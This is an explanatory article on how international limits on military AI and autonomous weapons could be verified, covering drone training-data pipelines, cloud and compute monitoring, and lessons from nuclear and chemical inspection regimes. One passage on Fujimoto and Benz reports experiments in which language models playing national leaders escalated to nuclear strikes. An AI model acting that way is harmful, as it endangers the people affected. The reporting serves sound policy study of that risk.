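# Monitoring cloud services and sensor networks to verify limits on military AI

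## How military AI is built and what verification means

Many governments and humanitarian organisations want an international agreement that limits military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their proposals concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Such an agreement would need some means of verification, the arms control term for checking that the parties comply.

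For older weapons, verification consists largely of finding and counting objects. Satellites photograph missile silos and inspectors count launchers. Software offers much less to count. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that verification is difficult because the code is complex, and even skilled engineers often cannot decipher it when machine learning has produced it; because states keep their algorithms secret; and because there is no outward sign that an AI is running. A drone that fires on its own, for example, can look identical to one that waits for an operator's approval.

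One proposal is therefore to monitor the places where a weapon's AI is developed. Recognition software is trained on large collections of recorded examples, which a military has to gather, move, store and process somewhere. It does this with sensor networks, communication links, cloud storage and data centres, referred to here as data aggregation infrastructure. No verification regime of this kind exists. Most published work on verifying AI agreements is about monitoring computing power rather than data, although the same buildings often house both.

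### From the camera to the weapon

A drone that recognises vehicles is a useful example because its software is ordinary and every step of its development leaves traces.

The work starts with a reconnaissance drone filming roads and fields with a daylight camera, and often an infrared one. The drone saves the video to an onboard recorder, along with the time, its position and the direction the camera pointed. At this stage the training data is a set of files on a disk or memory card.

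The aircraft sends some of its video during flight, by radio to a ground station or, beyond the horizon, by satellite. Compressed high-definition video needs roughly 5 megabits per second, so an hour of flight produces about 2.25 gigabytes. Encryption hides the images, but anyone with a suitable receiver can still detect the transmission and measure its frequency and duration. The rest of the video may never be transmitted, since a technician can take out the disk and carry it to a computer.

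The files then go onto servers in a building with a power supply and cooling. The storage system logs how much data came in, which account uploaded it and who opened it later. These logs are metadata, which are records of how a service is used rather than the content it holds.

Raw video is of limited use until somebody marks what is in it. Annotators draw a box around each vehicle in selected frames and assign it a class, such as tank, truck or civilian car. Software often proposes the boxes and people correct them. This step produces a small file of coordinates and class names for each frame, along with contracts with a labelling company, user accounts, and written instructions on which classes exist and how to settle doubtful cases. Those instructions may be the most revealing documents, because they list what the developer wants the software to tell apart. They are also content rather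 than metadata, so a military would guard them closely. Wartime footage is especially valuable, which is why Ukraine's collections of drone video have drawn so much interest.

Training takes place on specialised chips. The model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an image into predicted boxes and classes. A training program feeds the model a batch of labelled frames, compares its predictions with the annotators' boxes, and condenses the mismatch into a single error figure, *L*. It then shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

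*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Developers seldom start from nothing. They commonly take a public model that somebody has already trained on everyday photographs and adjust it to military footage, which saves much of the computing. The physical traces of training are the chips, the electricity they draw and the heat they give off. The records are a job log, a count of chip-hours and a file of finished weights.

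Engineers next test the model on footage kept out of training. Suppose this footage contains 1,200 vehicles, and the model reports 1,000 detections, of which 900 are correct. Its precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 90 per cent. Its recall, the share of vehicles that it found, is 75 per cent. A flight test over a range with real or dummy vehicles usually follows. This is one of the few steps that an outsider might photograph.

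To install the model, engineers shrink it until it runs on a small processor aboard the drone, and load it by cable, memory card or radio update. The drone can then recognise vehicles without a connection to the data centre. Somebody must also decide at this point where the detections go. They can appear as boxes on the screen of an operator, who decides whether to attack, or they can go straight to the guidance system and the warhead. Only the second design makes the drone an autonomous weapon, but the footage, labels, chips and weights from the earlier steps can be the same in both.

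Developers keep retraining the software after delivery. Drones in the field bring back footage of mud, smoke, new camouflage and vehicle types that the first annotators never saw, and the developer labels the images the software got wrong and trains a new version. A military that wants its software to keep up with an enemy's countermeasures will repeat this for as long as it uses the weapon. This helps monitors, because a regular flow of data between the front, a data store and a training site is much harder to hide than a single transfer.

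### Sensors as the thing watched and the means of watching

Sensor networks are both a subject of verification and a tool for it. The monitored state's drones, ground cameras, radars and reconnaissance satellites collect the training data, so a verifier may want to know how many there are and where their output goes. The verifier uses its own sensors, such as imaging satellites, infrared instruments and radio receivers, to observe the other side's drones and data centres. When a state uses its own remote sensors to check compliance with a treaty, arms control lawyers call them national technical means, and some treaties protect satellites used this way from interference.

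A satellite image of a foreign airfield may help verify an agreement and also be added to a training set of labelled aircraft pictures. A rule that restricted the gathering of all military imagery would therefore also restrict the means of checking compliance.

### Whose computers hold the data

The servers in the example can be in different places. *Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of servers, storage and applications that a third party manages. In a commercial or public cloud, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Alibaba Cloud, many customers share the same hardware while the system keeps their data separate, and the provider meters each customer's use to bill for it. A private cloud serves a single organisation,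 a community cloud serves several with similar needs, such as agencies of allied governments, and a hybrid cloud keeps sensitive data on private machines while other work goes to public ones. A sovereign cloud keeps data, and usually the staff who run it, under the law of one state. An air-gapped cloud has no physical connection to public networks, and militaries use it for classified work, although a commercial company may have built it and may even operate it. On-premises computing involves no cloud provider, because the ministry or the weapons maker owns the servers and runs them in its own building. A verifier will care most about who holds the usage records, which an outside company has in a public cloud but only the organisation under scrutiny has when the computing is on-premises.

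### Verification and Nitze's standard

UN bodies define verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Mittelsteadt, who adopts that definition, warns that computer scientists use the same word for checking whether a program behaves as expected. Vehicle-detection software, for example, could pass every such check and still be part of a forbidden weapon.

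The judgement need not be certain. Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, set out the standard that arms control specialists still cite. If the other side breaks the limits in a "militarily significant way", the verifying state should be able to detect the violation early enough to respond effectively and so deny the violator its benefit. The standard tolerates small breaches. Converting a dozen drones in a workshop would probably not affect the balance between two large armies, but converting many thousands might.

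The rest of the standard comes down to a comparison of times. If *t*(benefit) is the time from the start of a violation until it yields a military advantage, then verification is good enough when

*t*(detection) + *t*(response) < *t*(benefit).

A state that digs new missile silos needs many months before it gains anything, and satellites can observe the work during that time. A state that already owns thousands of drones with a vehicle detector and an operator who approves each attack could remove the approval step with a software update, possibly within days. That leaves almost no time for detection, and hardly any method would be quick enough. A verifier has more time only if the violation has to start earlier, with collecting footage or training a model. But those steps may be legal, since drones with an operator need them too.

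Mittelsteadt accepts that a state with enough will and resources could deceive its inspectors. He adds a more modest aim to Nitze's, which is to make a potential cheat unsure of getting away with it. A method that fails Nitze's test can still deter some cheating this way. How much it deters depends on what a state stands to gain, and a state may accept considerable risk to get a fleet of weapons that need no operators.

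Verification methods differ in how much the verifier interferes and in whether the monitored state consents, two distinctions that discussions of AI tend to conflate. Passive monitoring means observing signals or records that an activity produces anyway, without entering the site or altering the system. Intrusive verification involves entering the site, accessing internal systems or attaching equipment. Unilateral verification is done without the monitored state's help, while cooperative verification relies on its active participation.

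| | Unilateral | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | A satellite photographs a data centre; a receiver picks up a drone's radio link | A state lets a cloud provider hand over usage records that it already keeps for billing |
| **Intrusive** | An intelligence service breaks into a military network | Inspectors enter a site or examine a weapon's software |

Cloud records show why the distinction matters. They are passive, because the provider would have kept them anyway, but an outside state cannot inspect them the way it can photograph a roof from orbit. It needs the consent of the provider or of a government with power over the provider, or it has to steal them. Some techniques are hard to place in the table. Mittelsteadt proposes a device that would read the faint electromagnetic radiation a weapon's electronics emit as code runs, because a change in the pattern could reveal tampering.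 The electronics emit this radiation anyway, but someone has to attach the device to the weapon with the owner's permission.

### What an agreement might restrict

The choice of what to observe follows from what the parties have promised, and proposals differ a good deal on that.

An agreement could ban a class of weapon, such as autonomous weapons that target people. Verifiers would look for the weapons in factories, on test ranges and on the battlefield. This works well when the banned class has a visible feature, such as its size or type of launcher. But if banned and permitted drones differ only in their software, counting drones won't show whether any of them are banned.

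An agreement could instead restrict a function, such as firing without a human decision, whatever the weapon. Mittelsteadt points out that a drone is a set of subsystems (navigation, communications, targeting, firing and others) and that the problem is often less the presence of AI than its ability to command a critical subsystem. Verifiers would then need to establish where the firing command comes from, and the evidence for that is inside the weapon or in records of its use. Footage in a data centre is only indirect evidence, because it may show that a state could build a weapon that fires by itself, but not that it has built one.

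Verifying a restriction on datasets would centre on data infrastructure. States might agree, for example, not to compile labelled images of people for use in targeting. The verifier would have to learn what the files contain, because the amount of storage used doesn't distinguish these images from weather footage. Establishing the purpose of a dataset would be even harder, because a city traffic department's labelled pictures of trucks can also be used to train a military vehicle detector.

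Finally, the parties could limit computing power. They would express the limit as a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a quantity of chips, often in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chips are physical objects that use electricity, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide, which helps explain why researchers have concentrated on this option. But it is also the option furthest removed from the weapon. Total chip-hours do not show whether the chips trained a vehicle detector or a translation program, and a limit high enough to leave civilian industry unaffected might not constrain a small military model.

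### Where diplomacy stands

Negotiators have not settled which of these things, if any, states will restrict. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers the technology. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported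 or were open to a binding instrument.

The conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The instrument's legal form matters for verification, which means judging whether a party meets its obligations. A voluntary framework might contain few obligations precise enough to judge.

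Separately, the leaders of the United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the United States, they also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to set up a line of communication for incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these arrangements do not amount to arms control because they include no enforcement or verification mechanisms. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation.

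Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's own account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI, as *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the day of the meeting.

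Without a text, the content of the understanding has to be taken from Bessent, who described it in two ways. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him saying first in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first version but probably not the second.

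## The case for monitoring clouds and sensors

Whichever of Bessent's two versions the leaders meant, an outsider would struggle to check it, because the human's part in an attack depends largely on software. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) calls military AI "comparatively invisible" and adds that it has many civilian uses and improves faster than diplomats can follow.

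People who favour monitoring infrastructure accept all of this, but they argue that the equipment behind the software is mostly expensive, bulky and slow to build. A state can rewrite a drone's software in an evening, but it cannot build or hide a large data centre that fast. They add that some of the equipment belongs to commercial companies with billing records.

Errors in stored military data can also contribute to civilian deaths. On 28 February 2026, during US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform, which still listed the school as a military compound. The case is a good reason to care about military data but a weaker reason to monitor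 it from outside, since storage volumes and traffic would have looked the same if the entry had been correct.

### Five properties of compute

The fullest version of the argument concerns computing power rather than data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, gives five technical reasons for basing verification on computing power. Developers need it, and the amount they use to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Outsiders can detect it, because large clusters of chips take up buildings and draw power. Suppliers can withhold it, unlike a file that anyone can copy. Inspectors can measure it in operations per second or memory. Few companies control it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

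Training data has the first of these properties but not much of the rest. A military needs footage to build a vehicle detector, but the board itself describes data as easier to copy and harder to monitor than compute. Gigabytes are easy to count, but the count is not very informative, and any army unit with a few drones can film its own footage. The point about buildings and companies carries over best. If a military keeps its footage in a commercial cloud, the provider has records about the storage as well as the chips.

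The board would use those providers as intermediaries. Before training a highly capable model, a developer would notify its government or an international body, and the cloud company would confirm that the developer had done so before granting access to the chips. Airlines already check passenger lists and banks check identities in a similar way. The scheme would at first cover only large training runs, which would exempt small firms but might also leave out small military models.

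### A Global AI Monitoring Network

A proposal from Uppsala University in Sweden goes further and describes a whole inspection system. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with the university's treaty data. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari ask what inspections a multilateral AI treaty would need if the United States and China signed one, leaving aside whether they ever would.

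Their first layer is a Global AI Monitoring Network that would continuously track four kinds of signal. Power-grid data would show where large computing sites draw electricity, and semiconductor export data would show where the chips went. Usage patterns for cloud APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs request computing and other services, would show changes in demand. The fourth signal is voluntary telemetry, measurements that operators agree to let their equipment send automatically. All four mainly concern computing, although cloud records could also cover stored data.

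On-site inspections form the second layer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the network detected an anomaly or a member state requested a visit. For example, a site's electricity use might triple with no record of new chips arriving. The cause could be smuggled chips or an aluminium smelter next door on the same grid connection, and inspectors would have to visit the site to find out.

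The third and most original element is an automatic challenge inspection. Some treaties let one state accuse another and demand an inspection, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to use this right when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. They would therefore let a sufficiently large computing anomaly trigger the inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

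Much depends on where the trigger is set, which the proposal leaves to later work. Suppose, for illustration, that the network monitors 2,000 data centres, 10 of which are breaking the treaty, and the trigger catches nine of those but also goes off at 2 per cent of the compliant sites. Inspectors would then visit about 49 sites and find a violation at nine. That number of visits is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, performed more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, by its own count. But some of the other 40 sites would belong to defence ministries that had done nothing wrong and would still have to admit inspectors.

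Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for this work, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has experience of involving industry, with a technical design taken from the nuclear test-ban network. They also list three ways AI differs from the weapons these bodies deal with. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge how dangerous a capability is as well as whether something is present. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

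### What the treaty record supports

The case for putting remote monitoring first rests partly on the university's database of arms control agreements. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the database covers agreements since 1817, and the centre first released it in June 2024. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the part that lists verified compliance mechanisms, the separate arrangements in a treaty for checking the parties, and counted 99 of them in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, a second team from the sprint, counts the same 99 mechanisms but only 31 agreements.

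Under each mechanism, the inspector is either the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. The other 38 mechanisms are all in multilateral treaties. Calculated from percentages given by Chennery and colleagues, the parties inspect under 20 of these, a new body under 10 and an existing organisation under eight. Two rivals can organise mutual visits, but a hundred states would find it very hard. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

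Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. They conclude from this that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use inspections as a backup.

The finding deserves some caution. Institutions run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, and the team gives the ratio without the underlying counts. If 7 of those 21 and 3 of the other 78 used remote monitoring, the ratio would be 8.7, but one more among the 78 would lower it to 6.5. The subject matter may also explain much of the gap. The team's two named examples, the IAEA and the test-ban organisation, deal with nuclear material and nuclear explosions, which suit cameras and distant sensors. So the record shows that international bodies can run such systems for decades, but not that remote monitoring works for everything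 an institution might need to monitor.

The same data also complicates the plan because all 10 clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, are in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect states to keep doing some of the monitoring of power use and chips themselves, and recognise that a multilateral treaty protecting this monitoring would be new. Chennery and colleagues are more cautious. They would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments while preparing an international inspectorate for the long term. They do find one point in favour of institutions, which carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data.

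A third team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their verification is in *Trust but Quantify*, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty with no agreed verification protocol, scored 18.82. They conclude that multilateral treaties get weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. For AI, they consider reporting duties and automatic triggers realistic, and deep access to systems or training data much less so. This supports the outer layer of the Uppsala design but goes against any plan in which inspectors open the datasets.

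The historical record also gives limited grounds for confidence. Wan, Tefera and colleagues found that nearly 40 per cent of 128 agreements had no oversight, and that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

### Seismometers, cameras and seals

The test-ban network is the more ambitious of the two models. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is building 337 facilities in 89 countries, of which 321 are monitoring stations and 16 are laboratories. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists 170 seismic stations that detect shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans, 60 infrasound stations for very low sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026, CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities.

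Some stations record seismic and sound waves, which help locate an event and suggest whether it was natural or man-made. Others collect radioactive debris, which is needed to reliably establish that an explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* explains that each particulate station sends in a daily gamma-ray spectrum, a plot of how much radiation arrived at each energy. Because isotopes emit gamma rays at known energies, the peaks identify which ones were in the air. Analysts also know which isotopes a nuclear explosion creates and in what ratios. They sort samples into five levels, and a level 5 sample, which may contain several isotopes from a nuclear explosion, goes to two laboratories for further analysis that can take a week.

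The physics of a nuclear explosion produces a signal that few other activities resemble, though there is some overlap. Radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test, also comes from civilian sources in similar concentrations, and the CTBTO is still working on how to tell the two sources apart.

Training an AI model leaves no trace comparable to the isotopes released by a nuclear test. An AI monitoring network would have something like seismic stations, which detect that a large event has happened and where, but no equivalent of radionuclide stations, which identify what the event was. Present methods can only partly determine the kind of computation from power and traffic measurements.

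The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how a distinctive signal can help verify an arms limit. The United States had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Engineers built a detector that distinguished them by the pattern of neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors would face the same problem with two drones that differ only in whether an operator must approve the attack, but no existing instrument can detect that difference from outside.

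The IAEA instead starts with a state's declaration of its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check the declaration, then leave cameras and seals behind to detect changes. A seal shows whether anybody has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records who came near. The IAEA reported that in 2023 it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. Its inspectors still spent 14,302 days in the field that year. They also took 565 samples of nuclear material, which, like the test-ban isotopes, can be identified in a laboratory.

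This arrangement suits chips better than data. A declared chip has a physical location, and a seal could show whether somebody had removed it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions a related device, a meter fitted to existing hardware that would record each chip's energy use and report any tampering. But a seal on a storage cabinet shows very little about the footage inside, because the owner may have copied it beforehand.

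Cameras and seals also depend on the host's permission. The IAEA's director general told its board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all in-field verification in Iran that February. The test-ban network depends less on permission because its stations in one country can detect an explosion in another. Of the signals in the Uppsala proposal, a verifier could collect export records and some power data without the monitored state's help, but it would lose cloud records and telemetry as soon as that state stopped cooperating.

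### Tracking only military compute

The Uppsala design would cover AI in general, whereas Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, would cover only military systems. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they call for infrastructure that can monitor how much compute each participating state uses to develop military AI, with safeguards against tampering. They note that limits on compute for general-purpose AI are contentious because they could harm innovation, privacy and economic competitiveness. A limit that applied only to military AI might avoid much of that opposition.

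They base the proposal on a hypothesis: that in military applications, growth in compute correlates more strongly with specific risks than it does in AI generally. Write *r* for the correlation between a model's training compute and some measure of the danger it poses. The hypothesis is then

*r*(military) > *r*(general).

Testing it would mean measuring what military models trained with different amounts of compute can do, then comparing the trend with the one for civilian models. Fujimoto and Benz name three areas to study: autonomous weapons, tactical decision-making and strategic planning. They present no measurements of their own and say the research still has to be done. They do discuss experiments in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated to nuclear strikes. Those experiments are relevant to whether such models are dangerous, but they don't show whether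 the danger rises with compute.

The hypothesis seems most plausible for strategic planning, where a military would probably use large language models, whose abilities have grown with scale. It looks much weaker for autonomous weapons. Removing the need for an operator to approve a drone's strikes takes no training compute. More compute might improve the drone's recall or precision, but better precision could mean it hits fewer civilian cars by mistake, which isn't obviously a greater risk.

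Restricting the scheme to military systems also requires the verifier to know which chips are doing military work. States could declare their military data centres, as they declare nuclear facilities, but a state that wanted to cheat would train its model in a civilian one. Catching that would require monitoring civilian data centres too, which would bring back the objections about privacy and competitiveness that the restriction was supposed to avoid.

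Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent. They also compare military AI with biological research, where private companies, widely available skills and dual uses have kept states from agreeing on verification for decades, and they expect AI to be harder still. Their research programme has a reasonable motive, but its central claim is untested.

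### Deterrence and early warning

Many of these difficulties matter less if monitoring doesn't have to prove compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three purposes for AI verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting states show that they are keeping their commitments. Evidence too weak to detect violations can still deter them and build confidence to some degree. Mittelsteadt presents this kind of deterrence as a modest aim alongside Nitze's standard.

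A simple model shows what deterrence requires. Let *G* be what a state gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the probability that they do. If a state that is caught also forfeits the gain, cheating is a bad bet when *p* · *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) · *G*, which rearranges to

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss from getting caught (*L*) is four times the gain from cheating, a one-in-five chance of detection (*p*) is enough to deter cheating. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the chance has to exceed four in five. Sensors and cloud records can raise *p*, but *L* depends on how strongly other governments are willing to respond, and they will respond less strongly when the accused state has an innocent explanation for the evidence.

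The nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network offers some experience of both detection and deterrence. The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have yet to ratify, but the network is already running. According to CTBTO (2026), it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests and can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing again. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, credits the treaty and its verification system with contributing to a strong global norm against testing. That is plausible, but states have other reasons not to test, and it is hard to separate the network's effect from the effect of those reasons.

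Seismic data is less conclusive for explosions below the 500-tonne threshold. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but CTBTO (2026) said that they were far below 500 tonnes and that this data alone could not establish their cause. The treaty provides for inspections that might settle such a dispute, but they are unavailable until it enters into force. Ambiguous cases would be much more common in an AI monitoring network, because nearly all its signals have innocent explanations, so the right to inspect would be needed from the beginning.

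Early warning requires less evidence than proving a violation. Suppose a state connects thousands of new border cameras and reconnaissance drones to a data centre that the army has just enlarged. A rival that sees the construction and the traffic can't conclude that the state is building autonomous weapons, but it can ask questions through diplomatic channels, look more closely with its own satellites and start work on countermeasures. In terms of Nitze's comparison of times, the response begins before anyone has established a violation, which may be the only way to keep up with a weapon that a software update can convert. But the warning could also push the rival to speed up its own programme in response to what turns out to be a border surveillance project.

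States can also build confidence by volunteering records to reassure their rivals. A state might publish the capacity of its military data centres, or let a cloud provider confirm that a certain project had ended, if this revealed nothing an enemy could use. Such disclosures would not expose a determined cheat, but unlike an international inspectorate, they would fit the kind of voluntary framework that the United States prefers in Geneva.

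## The case for checking the weapon or its use instead

Volunteered records about data centres would not show whether a human decides when a weapon fires, which is the central question in the Geneva talks. Sceptics of infrastructure monitoring would rather examine the weapon or the record of what it did. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that a weapon which already finds and tracks targets but waits for approval might need only a software switch to become fully autonomous. That change would not show up in a data centre's electricity use or a cloud provider's bills.

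### How verifiable are rules on weapons?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate several kinds of AI agreement twice, once as if states put them into force today and once after five years of serious preparation. The rating for rules on data-centre computing changes from "no" to "yes", while the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons changes only from "very limited" to "limited".

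The "yes" rating assumes that a state lets its rival inspect the hardware in its data centres, that equipment there produces digital fingerprints of the data and code in use, and that a neutral data centre later checks the fingerprinted material. This is much more intrusive than passive monitoring, so the rating does little to show that satellites or billing records could verify an agreement.

Both ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions: that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses.

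Weapons are hard to inspect, partly because they move. Inspectors can fit equipment to a data centre and come back to it, but an army may own thousands of drones and lose many of them every week. The transparency-security trade-off is also severe, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise a countermeasure, which gives states a strong reason to refuse access. Even if inspectors are allowed in, the owner can change the software as soon as they leave.

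Harack and colleagues only partly support the sceptics, however. They favour agreements on the inputs states need to build AI over agreements on how states use it, and compare this to controlling coal and steel rather than tanks. They differ from supporters of data monitoring mainly in which input they would control, and how.

### What outsiders learn about a computation

Harack and colleagues give unilateral observation only a supporting role. A satellite image shows roughly how large a data centre is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains, but neither shows what the hardware is doing. They call computation "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do the work and an outsider cannot tell which chip did it. If a state with 20 similar data centres promised not to train targeting software in any of them, its rival would need to know about the work in all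 20, and the state could move a forbidden job from one to another by copying some files.

An intelligence service might break into the network and find out. But it can lose access whenever the rival changes its security, and a government that publishes the evidence may reveal its methods. The rival may also lack comparable access, which matters if both sides need reassurance.

Unilateral observation has worked for other weapons. Harack and colleagues note that states verified every nuclear arms agreement before the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that way. The SALT agreements, for instance, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. For AI, however, Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to be most useful for catching a state that leaves a site out of its declaration.

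It is also harder to prove that a state lacks an AI capability than that it has one. A state can demonstrate a capability it has, but no single demonstration can show that none of its laboratories is working on one. Verifiers usually deal with this by checking what a state has declared and then looking for omissions, which is much easier when what they are checking exists in a known quantity.

### Chips can be counted, data can be copied

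Chips come closer to that condition than data does. Let *C* be the number of chips a state is known to own, *D* the number whose work inspectors have accounted for, and *S* the number it has obtained secretly. The number available for hidden work is then

*H* = (*C* − *D*) + *S*.

If a state owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 97,000, hidden work can use at most the other 3,000 plus any chips the state has smuggled in or made in secret. This gives the verifier an upper limit, which falls with each additional chip that inspectors account for. The method is imperfect because the quantity smuggled or made in secret (*S*) is unknown, and because the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge.

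Such subtraction doesn't work for training data, because data is so easy to copy that there is no fixed total to subtract from. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a dataset.

Data is also easy to divide. A military could split its footage among hundreds of disks in ordinary offices and never build a large archive. It might not need to combine the footage even for training, because in federated learning each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model's weights. Harack and colleagues say the technique could make data easier to govern, because a model can learn from private data without revealing it. But it would also let a military train a single model without the central data store that monitors hoped to watch.

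A further difficulty is that footage can be reused without being used up. Video that a border service lawfully recorded for surveillance can later train any number of targeting models. A chip can also serve many purposes, but its capacity is limited, and any computing time used for a translation program is unavailable for a vehicle detector.

Supporters of data monitoring can reply that collecting data takes far more time and effort than copying it. An ordinary disk that writes 200 megabytes a second could copy 1,000 hours of drone video, at the 2.25 gigabytes an hour given earlier, in about three hours. Recording that video would take ten drones 25 days if each filmed for four hours a day, and would also require crews, batteries, and something worth filming. If the enemy then changed its camouflage, some of that work would have to be repeated. Supporters could therefore argue that a verifier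 should monitor the collection of new data rather than try to control data that already exists.

The reply works well for an army at war that has to keep retraining its software. It is weaker in peacetime, when a state can film its own vehicles on exercises or get footage from an ally. It also leaves the purpose of the flights unclear, because an army would fly most of them for reconnaissance anyway.

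Gubrud and Altmann offer some related support. They expected that a militarily potent autonomous weapon would need extensive development and testing in its fully autonomous mode, and that a state would find it hard to hide activity on that scale. Their argument concerns testing the weapon rather than collecting data. It is also more persuasive for a swarm designed to destroy major weapon systems, one of the cases that worried them, than for a small drone that a company can test over a farm.

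### Separating the AI from the trigger

Any method of checking the weapon has to deal with software updates. After passing an inspection, a state can install an update that makes the weapon violate the agreement, and can repeat it across a whole fleet.

Mittelsteadt proposes to limit what an inspection has to cover by dividing a drone into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors assume that AI may be present anywhere in a quarantine zone, and they have to establish whether anything there can command the weapon.

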